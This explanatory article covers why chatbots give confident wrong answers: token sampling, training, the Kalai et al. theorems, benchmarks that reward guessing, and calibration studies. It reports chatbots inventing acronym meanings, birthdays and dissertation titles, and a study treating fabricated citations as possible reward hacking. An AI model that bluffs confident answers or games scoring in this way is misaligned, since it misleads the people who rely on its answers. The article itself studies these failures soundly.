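# Confident wrong answers from automated answering systems

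## How an answering system produces an answer

An answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer that no person has written or checked. Most today are chatbots and search assistants that run on language models, which are large neural networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Many of their answers are right, but the wrong ones often sound just as confident, which makes them hard to spot for anyone who does not already know the answer.

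In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three leading chatbots on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's model GPT-5, answered that the letters can mean different things and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and described it as listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three expansions are made up, and Claude's has no word starting with B. None of the chatbots searched the web, answered "I don't know" or asked which field the question came from.

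PGGB is real genetics software, the PanGenome Graph Builder, that compares many genomes without treating any one of them as the reference. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. The acronym is obscure, and nobody would blame a person for not knowing it. But it is odd to get three specific, unrelated answers instead of an admission of ignorance, and explaining this requires looking at how the text gets written.

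### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German example, the title of a paper by Einstein, in which 12 words break into 27 tokens. Splitting words can cause errors. The word "DEEPSEEK" becomes D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model never receives it letter by letter. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, and it answered 2 or 3 every time instead of 1.

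The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The columns on the right show the result of first dividing each score by a number called the temperature.

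| Next token | Score | Probability (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

The software then picks one token. Always picking the most probable one would give the same output for the same input, but the text tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A low temperature setting makes the most probable token even more likely to be drawn.

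Suppose the draw gives "all", which had a probability of 0.44. The software adds "all" to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the token after "So long and thanks for all". "The" gets 0.77. The loop repeats until the draw produces a token that marks the end of the text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" had a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Once "all" is in the text, the model conditions on it just as it does on the words the user typed. Later tokens can correct an earlier one, but the loop never removes it.

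The model answers a question by running the same loop on text that begins with the question. If the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for an answer, "Charles" is a very probable next token, and "Darwin" is very probable after it, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers and many mentions of Darwin. The loop has no separate step that checks the draft answer against a table of authors.

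The random draw is easy to see when the probabilities are spread out. Kalai's group asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers set the probabilities in two broad stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next word was "all", a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, while a probability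 of 0.08 would give 2.53. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process on more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The model acquires a lot of knowledge this way, because knowledge helps it predict text. It is hard to predict the words after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" without some information about Virginia Woolf in the parameters. But the penalty depends only on which words came next in the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text provides examples of fluent language but no labels that mark statements as true or false.

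The result is a base model, which continues text well but is not yet a good assistant. *Post-training*, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three steps, adjusts its behaviour. Instruction tuning continues the training on instructions and questions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes that kind of response more probable. The last step rewards the model for correct answers to tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems.

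Training on checkable tasks has helped to produce what developers call reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before the final answer. This can help a great deal. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and correctly counted one D. But the answer can still be wrong, because the intermediate steps are tokens generated by the same loop. The DeepSeek chatbot that came up with "Perfect Guard Group Buy" had its reasoning mode switched on.

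Post-training also changes how often a model produces "I don't know". In principle, it could have made that the likely reply to the PGGB question. Post-training often doesn't do this, in large part because of how developers score their models.

### What search adds

People usually use a model through a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. The company that makes the model (the provider) may not be the organisation that offers it to the public (the deployer). An airline or a bank, for instance, can build a customer service chatbot on another company's model. The deployer can also write standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the software places ahead of whatever the user types without showing them to the user.

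A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training text, and the model on its own has no access to documents that were never in that text, such as a patient's records or a firm's internal rules. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software uses the question to search the web or a store of documents, ranks the results, and adds the best passages to the text that the model continues. If the abstract of the genomics paper is placed before the question, "PanGenome" should become a highly probable continuation of "PGGB stands for". The user can also get a link to the passage and check it, which may be as useful as the better answer.

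Search changes the text that the model continues, but the model still continues it in the same way. It can misreport a passage in its context, and the passage itself can be wrong. In the classic ranking method that Jurafsky and Martin describe, a document scores well if it shares words with the question, with extra weight for rare words. This score measures relevance, so a false rumour that shares the question's words can score well. The system also has to run a search, and it did not do so for the PGGB question.

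### Why a false date reads like a true one

Language models almost never misspell a word or leave a bracket open, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that appear in practically every sentence of the training text. No such pattern links a person's birthday to their name or profession, so a model can produce the date reliably only if the training text contained it, preferably many times. Only one of the 365 possible dates is right, but all of them fit the sentence "She was born on..." equally well.

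In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) contrast using a language model to predict text with using it to state facts. A phone keyboard can reasonably suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", because either word is likely to come next. But when the same probabilities are used to write a statement about what a particular person had for lunch, a likely word is not enough, because the statement has to match what the person ate. A fact like that cannot be derived by rule from other facts.

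A model can therefore write a well-formed sentence around a date for which it has no firm basis. Kalai's group found the same effect when they asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, returned "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, while Meta's Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three answers look like dissertations in his field, but none has the right title or year.

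The finished text also does not show how probable each token was. A token that had a probability of 0.95 looks the same on the screen as one that had 0.05. The system produced "Charles Darwin" and "15 June" by the same procedure and in the same tone, so the manner of an answer is a poor guide to its truth. While writing, the system calculates probabilities that might warn the reader, but it usually discards them.

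### The basic terms

A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact, like the fund on the New York Stock Exchange. The term is established, although nothing here resembles a person seeing things that are not there. A *confabulation* is a hallucination in which the error is arbitrary, so asking again tends to give a different wrong answer, as with the three birthdays. *Abstention* means declining to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more information. Asking "PGGB in which field?" would have been an abstention.

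"Confidence" can mean two things here. *Stated confidence* is how sure the system says it is, in words or as a number, as in "I am 90% sure it is 15 June". *Token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the next piece of text, like the 0.44 for "all". One can compute a measure of confidence from these probabilities, but the user never sees it. Stated confidence and token probability can disagree, because the "90%" is also text that the loop produced. Token probability also applies to a particular wording, so "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" split the probability between them although they are the same answer.

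*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she forecasts an 80% chance of rain, and her other forecasts match the outcomes in the same way. *Overconfidence* is confidence that is higher, on average, than accuracy, as when a system gives its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right. A well-calibrated system can still give bad answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that was always wrong and always gave its confidence as 0% would have no calibration error.

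Three questions about confident wrong answers remain: how they differ from the mistakes people make, whether the system can detect them, and what they mean for the recipient, the person who receives the answer or has to live with its effects.

People often phrase the detection question as whether a chatbot is "aware" that it may be wrong. Awareness here means the ability to detect something and act on it, as a smoke alarm does with smoke. An answering system would need an internal signal that differs between the PGGB question and the Darwin question and changes the output, for instance by triggering a web search or an abstention. Researchers can test for both the signal and its effect without settling whether machines are conscious.

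## Why training rewards guessing

A language model could learn to output "I don't know" when someone asks for an obscure birthday. Kalai and colleagues, whose 2026 article in *Nature* supplied the PGGB example, give two reasons why models so often produce a date instead. After pretraining, a model produces some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could remove much of this false output, but developers mostly judge their models by tests that give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

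### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The pretraining half of the argument starts with judging whether a finished text is valid, which looks easier than writing one. Kalai's group call this yes-or-no classification the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can do it, if imperfectly, by counting a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. The theorem shows that a pretrained model that is bad at this task must also write false text, at roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges.

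To measure the judging, imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training data. The other half are errors, picked evenly from all the plausible errors there are. Theorem 1 is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
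- err is the probability that a text written by the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model gets wrong when it acts as the judge, with the cut-off at 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) is a calibration term. Take all the texts above the cut-off, and call this set T. The training source produces a text from T with probability p(T), and the model does so with probability p̂(T). δ is the difference between the two, ignoring its sign.

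The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Errors in the text would probably make the model do worse.

In the proof, the judge can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Half the test consists of |E| equally likely errors, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge accepts a text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes any error the judge accepts more than twice as often as that error appears in the test.

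Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up 30% of what the training source produces. Valid texts fill half the test, so this adds 15 percentage points to the judge's error rate. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output also lies below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for very little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, which makes the model's errors here about twice the judge's 15 points. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

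Without the calibration term the theorem would be false, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. If the training source abstains 10% of the time and this model always abstains, δ is 0.9. The judge rejects every valid text except "I don't know" and gets 45% of the test wrong. The bound is then 2 × 0.45 − 0.9 − |V|/|E| = −|V|/|E|, which is consistent with the model's error rate of zero.

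Pretraining does not produce such a model, because it pushes δ towards zero. If the model produced its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, multiplying their probabilities by one constant and rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1 would reduce the average training penalty. Training can therefore still easily improve a model with a large δ. A δ of zero is a weak kind of calibration, because even a useless model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have it. It also differs from the calibration of stated confidence, which compares how confident the model says it is with how often it is right, while δ compares how often the model and the training source produce certain texts.

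### Birthdays, capitals and Turing's estimate

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, and δ is 0 because nothing lies above the cut-off (assuming the training source always replies to such questions with a date). The theorem then requires an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%, so the bound is tight here.

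Developers can estimate how much of this ignorance to expect, even though nobody can count the birthdays missing from a body of text. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose that of ten mentions of birthdays, four are of Einstein's, three are of Darwin's, and three are of people who appear only once. The estimate is that 30% of further mentions will be of someone new. This is because if we remove one of the ten at random, the other nine will not include that person only if the person appeared once, which happens three times in ten.

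Kalai's group define the singleton rate as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Their Theorem 3 shows that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least about the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, provided people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

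The errors come from the birthdays the model never saw. The singletons, which it saw once and may well have memorised, only serve to estimate how many unseen birthdays there are. Kalai and colleagues make this precise in their supplement. Since the model's output cannot depend on a date that was not in its training data, they treat the right date as if it were drawn at random after training. On such a date the judge can do no better on average than a coin toss.

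Besides δ, two corrections lower the bound slightly below the singleton rate when the training set is large. For birthdays, the limited number of possible dates takes off half a percentage point. Chance variation in the sample takes off (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples that is another half a point, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 19%. With only a million examples it is 12 points, and the guarantee drops to about 8%. The bound could not be much higher, because the supplement describes a simple calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, spreads its guesses evenly over the rest, and has an error rate very close to 20%.

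Country capitals are at the other extreme. Each appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is practically zero and the theorem does not imply any errors. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not help much, because a calibrated model learns to give such answers about as often as they appear in the text. Nothing in pretraining ties them to the gaps in the model's own training data. The theorem already allows for training text that contains these examples.

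Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They used 10,000 statements about films to train models that predict each item only from the one before it. When they raised the share of facts that appeared only once from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose almost in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. One reason it didn't reach 100% is that calibration got worse at the same time, which the theory allows for.

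They then deliberately worsened the calibration of small neural language models trained on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40% in one model, T5-Small, without making its recall of facts worse than before. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. This supports the theory's claim that better calibration comes with more errors, but these models are tiny by current standards. The paper also lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, so the paper is not a very independent check on the theory.

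### Why invented references need another explanation

Chatbots are notorious for citing books and articles that don't exist. The singleton rate can't explain these errors the way it explains wrong birthdays, because a published article usually appears in many places, such as the author's web page, a CV, a publication server and other articles' reference lists. With few singletons, the theorem implies only a low minimum error rate, yet invented references have been one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination.

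Kalai's group attributes this to a poor model. The information is in the training data, but a neural network stores it less reliably than a plain database of titles would. Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is the same type of error, since tokens are a bad representation for counting letters. Their clearest example is an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", the previous two words are "out of" in both cases. The model can't reliably write "her mind" after one and "his mind" after the other, so at least half its answers will be wrong however much text it trains on.

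This is a reasonable diagnosis, but it makes the theory less predictive than the birthday example suggests. The singleton rate gives only a minimum error rate, so errors can be common even when the singleton rate is low. Developers also can't use the theorem to predict which well-documented facts a network will store badly.

### Ten questions

A model should learn to abstain during post-training. Suppose a model can reliably answer six questions on a ten-question test and has a one-in-four chance of getting each of the other four right. If it abstains on those four, it scores 6 points. If it guesses, it can expect one more right answer and three wrong ones, so with no penalty for wrong answers its expected score is 7.

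Even a birthday picked at random adds 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" adds nothing. In Observation 1, Kalai's group state formally that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model in the example would average only 4 points, and abstaining would score higher.

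With web search, the model has to guess on fewer questions, but training still rewards guessing whenever the search doesn't find an answer.

In June 2025 the group looked at ten influential benchmarks, which are standard tests that developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two popular leaderboards. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

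The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests out of 10. Even there, an abstention might get 3 or 4 for failing to help, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Language models used as markers also sometimes mark long wrong answers to mathematics problems as correct, which adds slightly to the reward for bluffing.

The survey is small, and the group chose the benchmarks themselves. Some tests do reward abstention. One test of social bias, for example, describes two people fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. More recently, Anthropic has reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. But it is hard to dispute that most of the scores developers announced in mid-2025 rewarded guessing.

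### Two models with similar knowledge

The group's best example compares two OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The group ran the test once with the questions alone and once with a note saying that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Instruction | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
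| Question only | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, a leaderboard that counts right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower score in the first run came from abstaining, not from knowing less. Earlier figures that Kalai and colleagues published on OpenAI's website show the same pattern. In those, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while a model listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

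The table also shows that when GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9, or nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one. It had been abstaining on the questions it was very likely to get wrong.

OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, which complicates this argument. A developer can evidently accept a worse headline score despite pressure from leaderboards, so that pressure doesn't determine how a model behaves.

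### What post-training does to the bound

Theorem 1 is true of every language model, including the ones behind today's chatbots. But it is informative only when δ is small, and post-training need not keep it small, because it optimises for things other than predicting text. In their 2025 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

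So the 20% figure is no longer a minimum for a chatbot. In a talk presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The *Nature* version argues that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it should abstain far more often than its training text does. But losing calibration does not guarantee fewer errors. After post-training, o4-mini still got three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrong.

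The theorem explains where the tendency to make up answers comes from, but it cannot explain by itself why a finished chatbot made up a meaning for PGGB. The claim that the tendency survives because of scoring has to rest on other, weaker evidence.

The most direct test so far is about invented references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. ("Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure.) Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations made fabrication much worse in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 points.

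That fits the idea that post-training teaches models to produce answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that the rise would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. The results could also arise because a model trained to follow instructions supplies citations when asked, whether or not it has any. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and I think the same verdict applies to the second half of the *Nature* paper.

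### Do human raters prefer assured answers?

Preference alignment is another source of reward besides benchmarks, and it rewards a model for the kinds of response that people pick. If raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones, the model will become more confident whether or not it becomes more accurate. A rater who doesn't look up the birthday can't tell a right date from a wrong one, and either date looks more helpful than "I don't know".

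*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that raters prefer responses that agree with them. This is slightly different from preferring assured responses, because it would reward an assured "yes, you're right" but could just as well punish an assured correction.

Naboulsi adds indirect evidence. A program that scored output only on the surface features of its citations, without checking whether the cited works existed, gave the post-trained models' output higher scores 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. People who don't check sources might judge the output the same way, but this result comes only from a program.

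Human ratings can also reduce false output. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues cites several studies in which training on preferences did so, particularly for common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which a rater can recognise. Ratings seem likely to help where the rater knows the answer and to encourage bluffing where the rater doesn't, but the evidence here doesn't settle this.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

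Several papers claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. OpenAI denies this in a summary of its own research, but the two sides are mostly proving different things.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as any computer program that turns a question into an answer. They define the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct answer to every question, and they count a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They number all the models and all the questions, then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question 10 instead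 differs from the answers of all the first ten models, and likewise for every other question, every model is wrong about infinitely many.

The proof correctly shows that no model, whatever its architecture or amount of training data, can learn every truth that a computer could calculate. But the mathematician built the "truth" in the proof specifically to contradict the models on the list. The proof gives no reason to think that facts about capitals or drug doses are like that, and it doesn't estimate how often a model would be wrong.

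Xu and his co-authors give some less artificial examples. A model that runs in a reasonable time can't list every 50-character string made from two letters, because there are more than a quadrillion of them. Such a model is guaranteed to fail at this task, though it could fail by declining to answer.

The definition matters most when a model declines to answer. Since there is only one correct output, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before answering one. They claim that once it answers some question outside its training data, there is some possible truth that makes the answer wrong. They also say that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can draw on outside knowledge, such as a search engine or a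 database, as many of the systems people use now can.

Later papers extend the argument without removing this limit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same diagonal construction. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) allows a question to have more than one correct answer, and illustrates the result by asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. No answer can succeed, and the paper also counts silence or refusal as failure. That may be a fair way to define the task, but a refusal does not mislead the user.

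*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the proofs but disputes their importance. Infinitely many mathematical functions are impossible to compute, yet computers are still very useful. Likewise, a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be useful if practically nobody asks them. For example, failing only on questions more than a million words long would be consistent with the proofs, but no user would notice.

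Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that never hallucinates. It combines a calculator with a fixed database of questions and answers. The system can answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations such as 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else.

That is also correct, but it shows only that an answering system can avoid false answers by refusing enough questions. It doesn't show that a system could answer nearly everything people ask of a chatbot and never be wrong. The same paper cites theoretical work on this trade-off by Kalavasis and colleagues, and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

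A developer can't promise a chatbot that answers every question correctly, but can choose how many questions it leaves unanswered to reduce false answers. The proofs that some errors are inevitable don't justify a chatbot inventing a fund on the New York Stock Exchange when it could have asked what the letters referred to.

### The objection that incentives are beside the point

The most direct published attack on the paper comes from Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and that no change in scoring can remove it. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of words and has no representation of the limits of its knowledge, so rewarding it for abstaining when uncertain makes no sense. They say it has to produce some text, and will produce fiction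 where the training data is thin.

The paper's critics are right that a better scoring rule doesn't add missing facts. But they describe the paper as if it attributed errors to incentives alone, when half of it is about errors that arise before any scoring. The argument in that half doesn't depend on transformers and would apply to any other kind of model fitted to text.

The real disagreement is over abstention. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a system that must always produce text can still produce "I don't know", but they say this would be just another learned pattern, with no connection to whether the model has the answer. GPT-5-mini's results are hard to reconcile with that claim. It was right on about 43% of the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer, but only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess were right. So even if a learned pattern triggered its abstentions,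 that pattern identified the harder questions fairly well.

The paper's own evidence is an experiment with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks the answer if the claim fails. It stopped all false answers in the tests. This is a good argument for checking answers against a database where a suitable one exists, but it doesn't show that other methods can't reduce errors. No complete database exists for most of what people ask a chatbot.

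A better objection is that nobody in this dispute has changed the reward during training and measured the effect on guessing. Kalai's group tested four leading models with stated penalties for wrong answers, but changed only the prompts. To show that scoring causes confident guessing, researchers would have to post-train two copies of the same base model, using a reward that treats abstentions like errors for one and a reward that penalises errors more than abstentions for the other, and then compare how often each makes things up. Naboulsi makes the same point about invented references, arguing that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could prove that the reward causes them.

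## How confident systems sound and how often they are right

Guessing would matter less if a system sounded less sure when it guessed, because users could rely on its confident answers and check the rest. To test whether this works, researchers need a way to measure confidence, and they use at least three.

A system's confidence can mean its token probability, its stated confidence, or its self-agreement, which is how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Stated confidence can be a number or just a tone, like DeepSeek's "Of course!" A system can largely agree with itself and still be wrong every time. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different answer each time it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, but its answers about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" were fairly consistent and all wrong.

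### Measuring calibration

Suppose a system answers 200 questions and states a confidence of 90%, 70% or 50% for each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points too high |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | equal |
| 50% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points too low |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal. Here the 90% answers fall well below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the 50% answers fall above it.

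Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the whole diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring the direction of the gap and weighting each row by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

In this formula, n is the number of answers in a table row and N is the total number of answers. For the table, this gives (100 × 20 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 15) / 200, or 13 points. Real systems produce many different confidence values, so researchers usually sort the answers into ten bins, such as 80% to 90%, and treat each bin as a row.

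The average confidence in the table is 76% and the accuracy is 69%, so the system is overconfident by 7 percentage points. This is less than the ECE because the underconfidence in the bottom row cancels out part of the overconfidence in the top row.

A system can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. This would happen if the system in the table stated 69% for every answer. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The system in the table gets 0.52, so its confidence is almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

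### Hard tests and easy tests

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

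The average depends a lot on which tests it includes. One of the six sets used logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and another used reading questions from the SAT, which is for college admission.

| Model | Logic: right | Logic: stated confidence | Reading: right | Reading: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 89% | 84% | 86% |
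| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 57 percentage points higher on the reading test than on the logic test, but its stated confidence was 6 points lower. It was very overconfident on the harder logic test and underconfident on the easier reading test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got nearly everything right on both tests and was underconfident on both. The tests are small, with 86 logic questions and 173 reading questions, but a 50-point gap between confidence and accuracy is too large to be a sampling accident.

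Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Part of it is arithmetic. A respondent who claimed 80% confidence in every answer would be overconfident on any test where they scored below 80% and underconfident on any test where they scored above it. The effect appears whenever difficulty changes confidence less than it changes accuracy, so it can arise without vanity or any other motive.

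Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so the group built a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty. The prompt states, for example, that an American man has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US government life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% confidence on average, but the real probability was just under 10%. When the guess could be off by up to 20 years, they stated about 81%, but the real probability was 92%.

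Claude Haiku 3 was the worst calibrated, stating 80% confidence on average for guesses that had a 53% chance of being right. Its overconfidence grew by almost a full point for each extra point of difficulty, about what would happen if its confidence didn't respond to difficulty at all.

The five reasoning models did much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and real probability, against 0.48 for the other six models. Some of this may be memory, since the life tables are public. An automated check found clear use of specific values from the tables in more than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses, yet that model's ECE was only 4 points. The hard-easy effect also persisted after excluding every response with any sign of memorised values.

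Because of this effect, "90% sure" has no fixed meaning for a user. The figure may be too low for a routine question and far too high for a difficult one, and someone who doesn't know the subject often can't tell which kind they have asked.

### Post-training and the model's "own" answers

OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, but it measured only that one model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the base and post-trained versions of six openly available models. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and read the token probabilities of the letters A to D.

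Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Placing the question in a chat format, with separate turns for the user and the assistant, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. In the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models, ECE rose from 6 points to 42. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence instead, the post-trained versions were still worse calibrated than the base versions.

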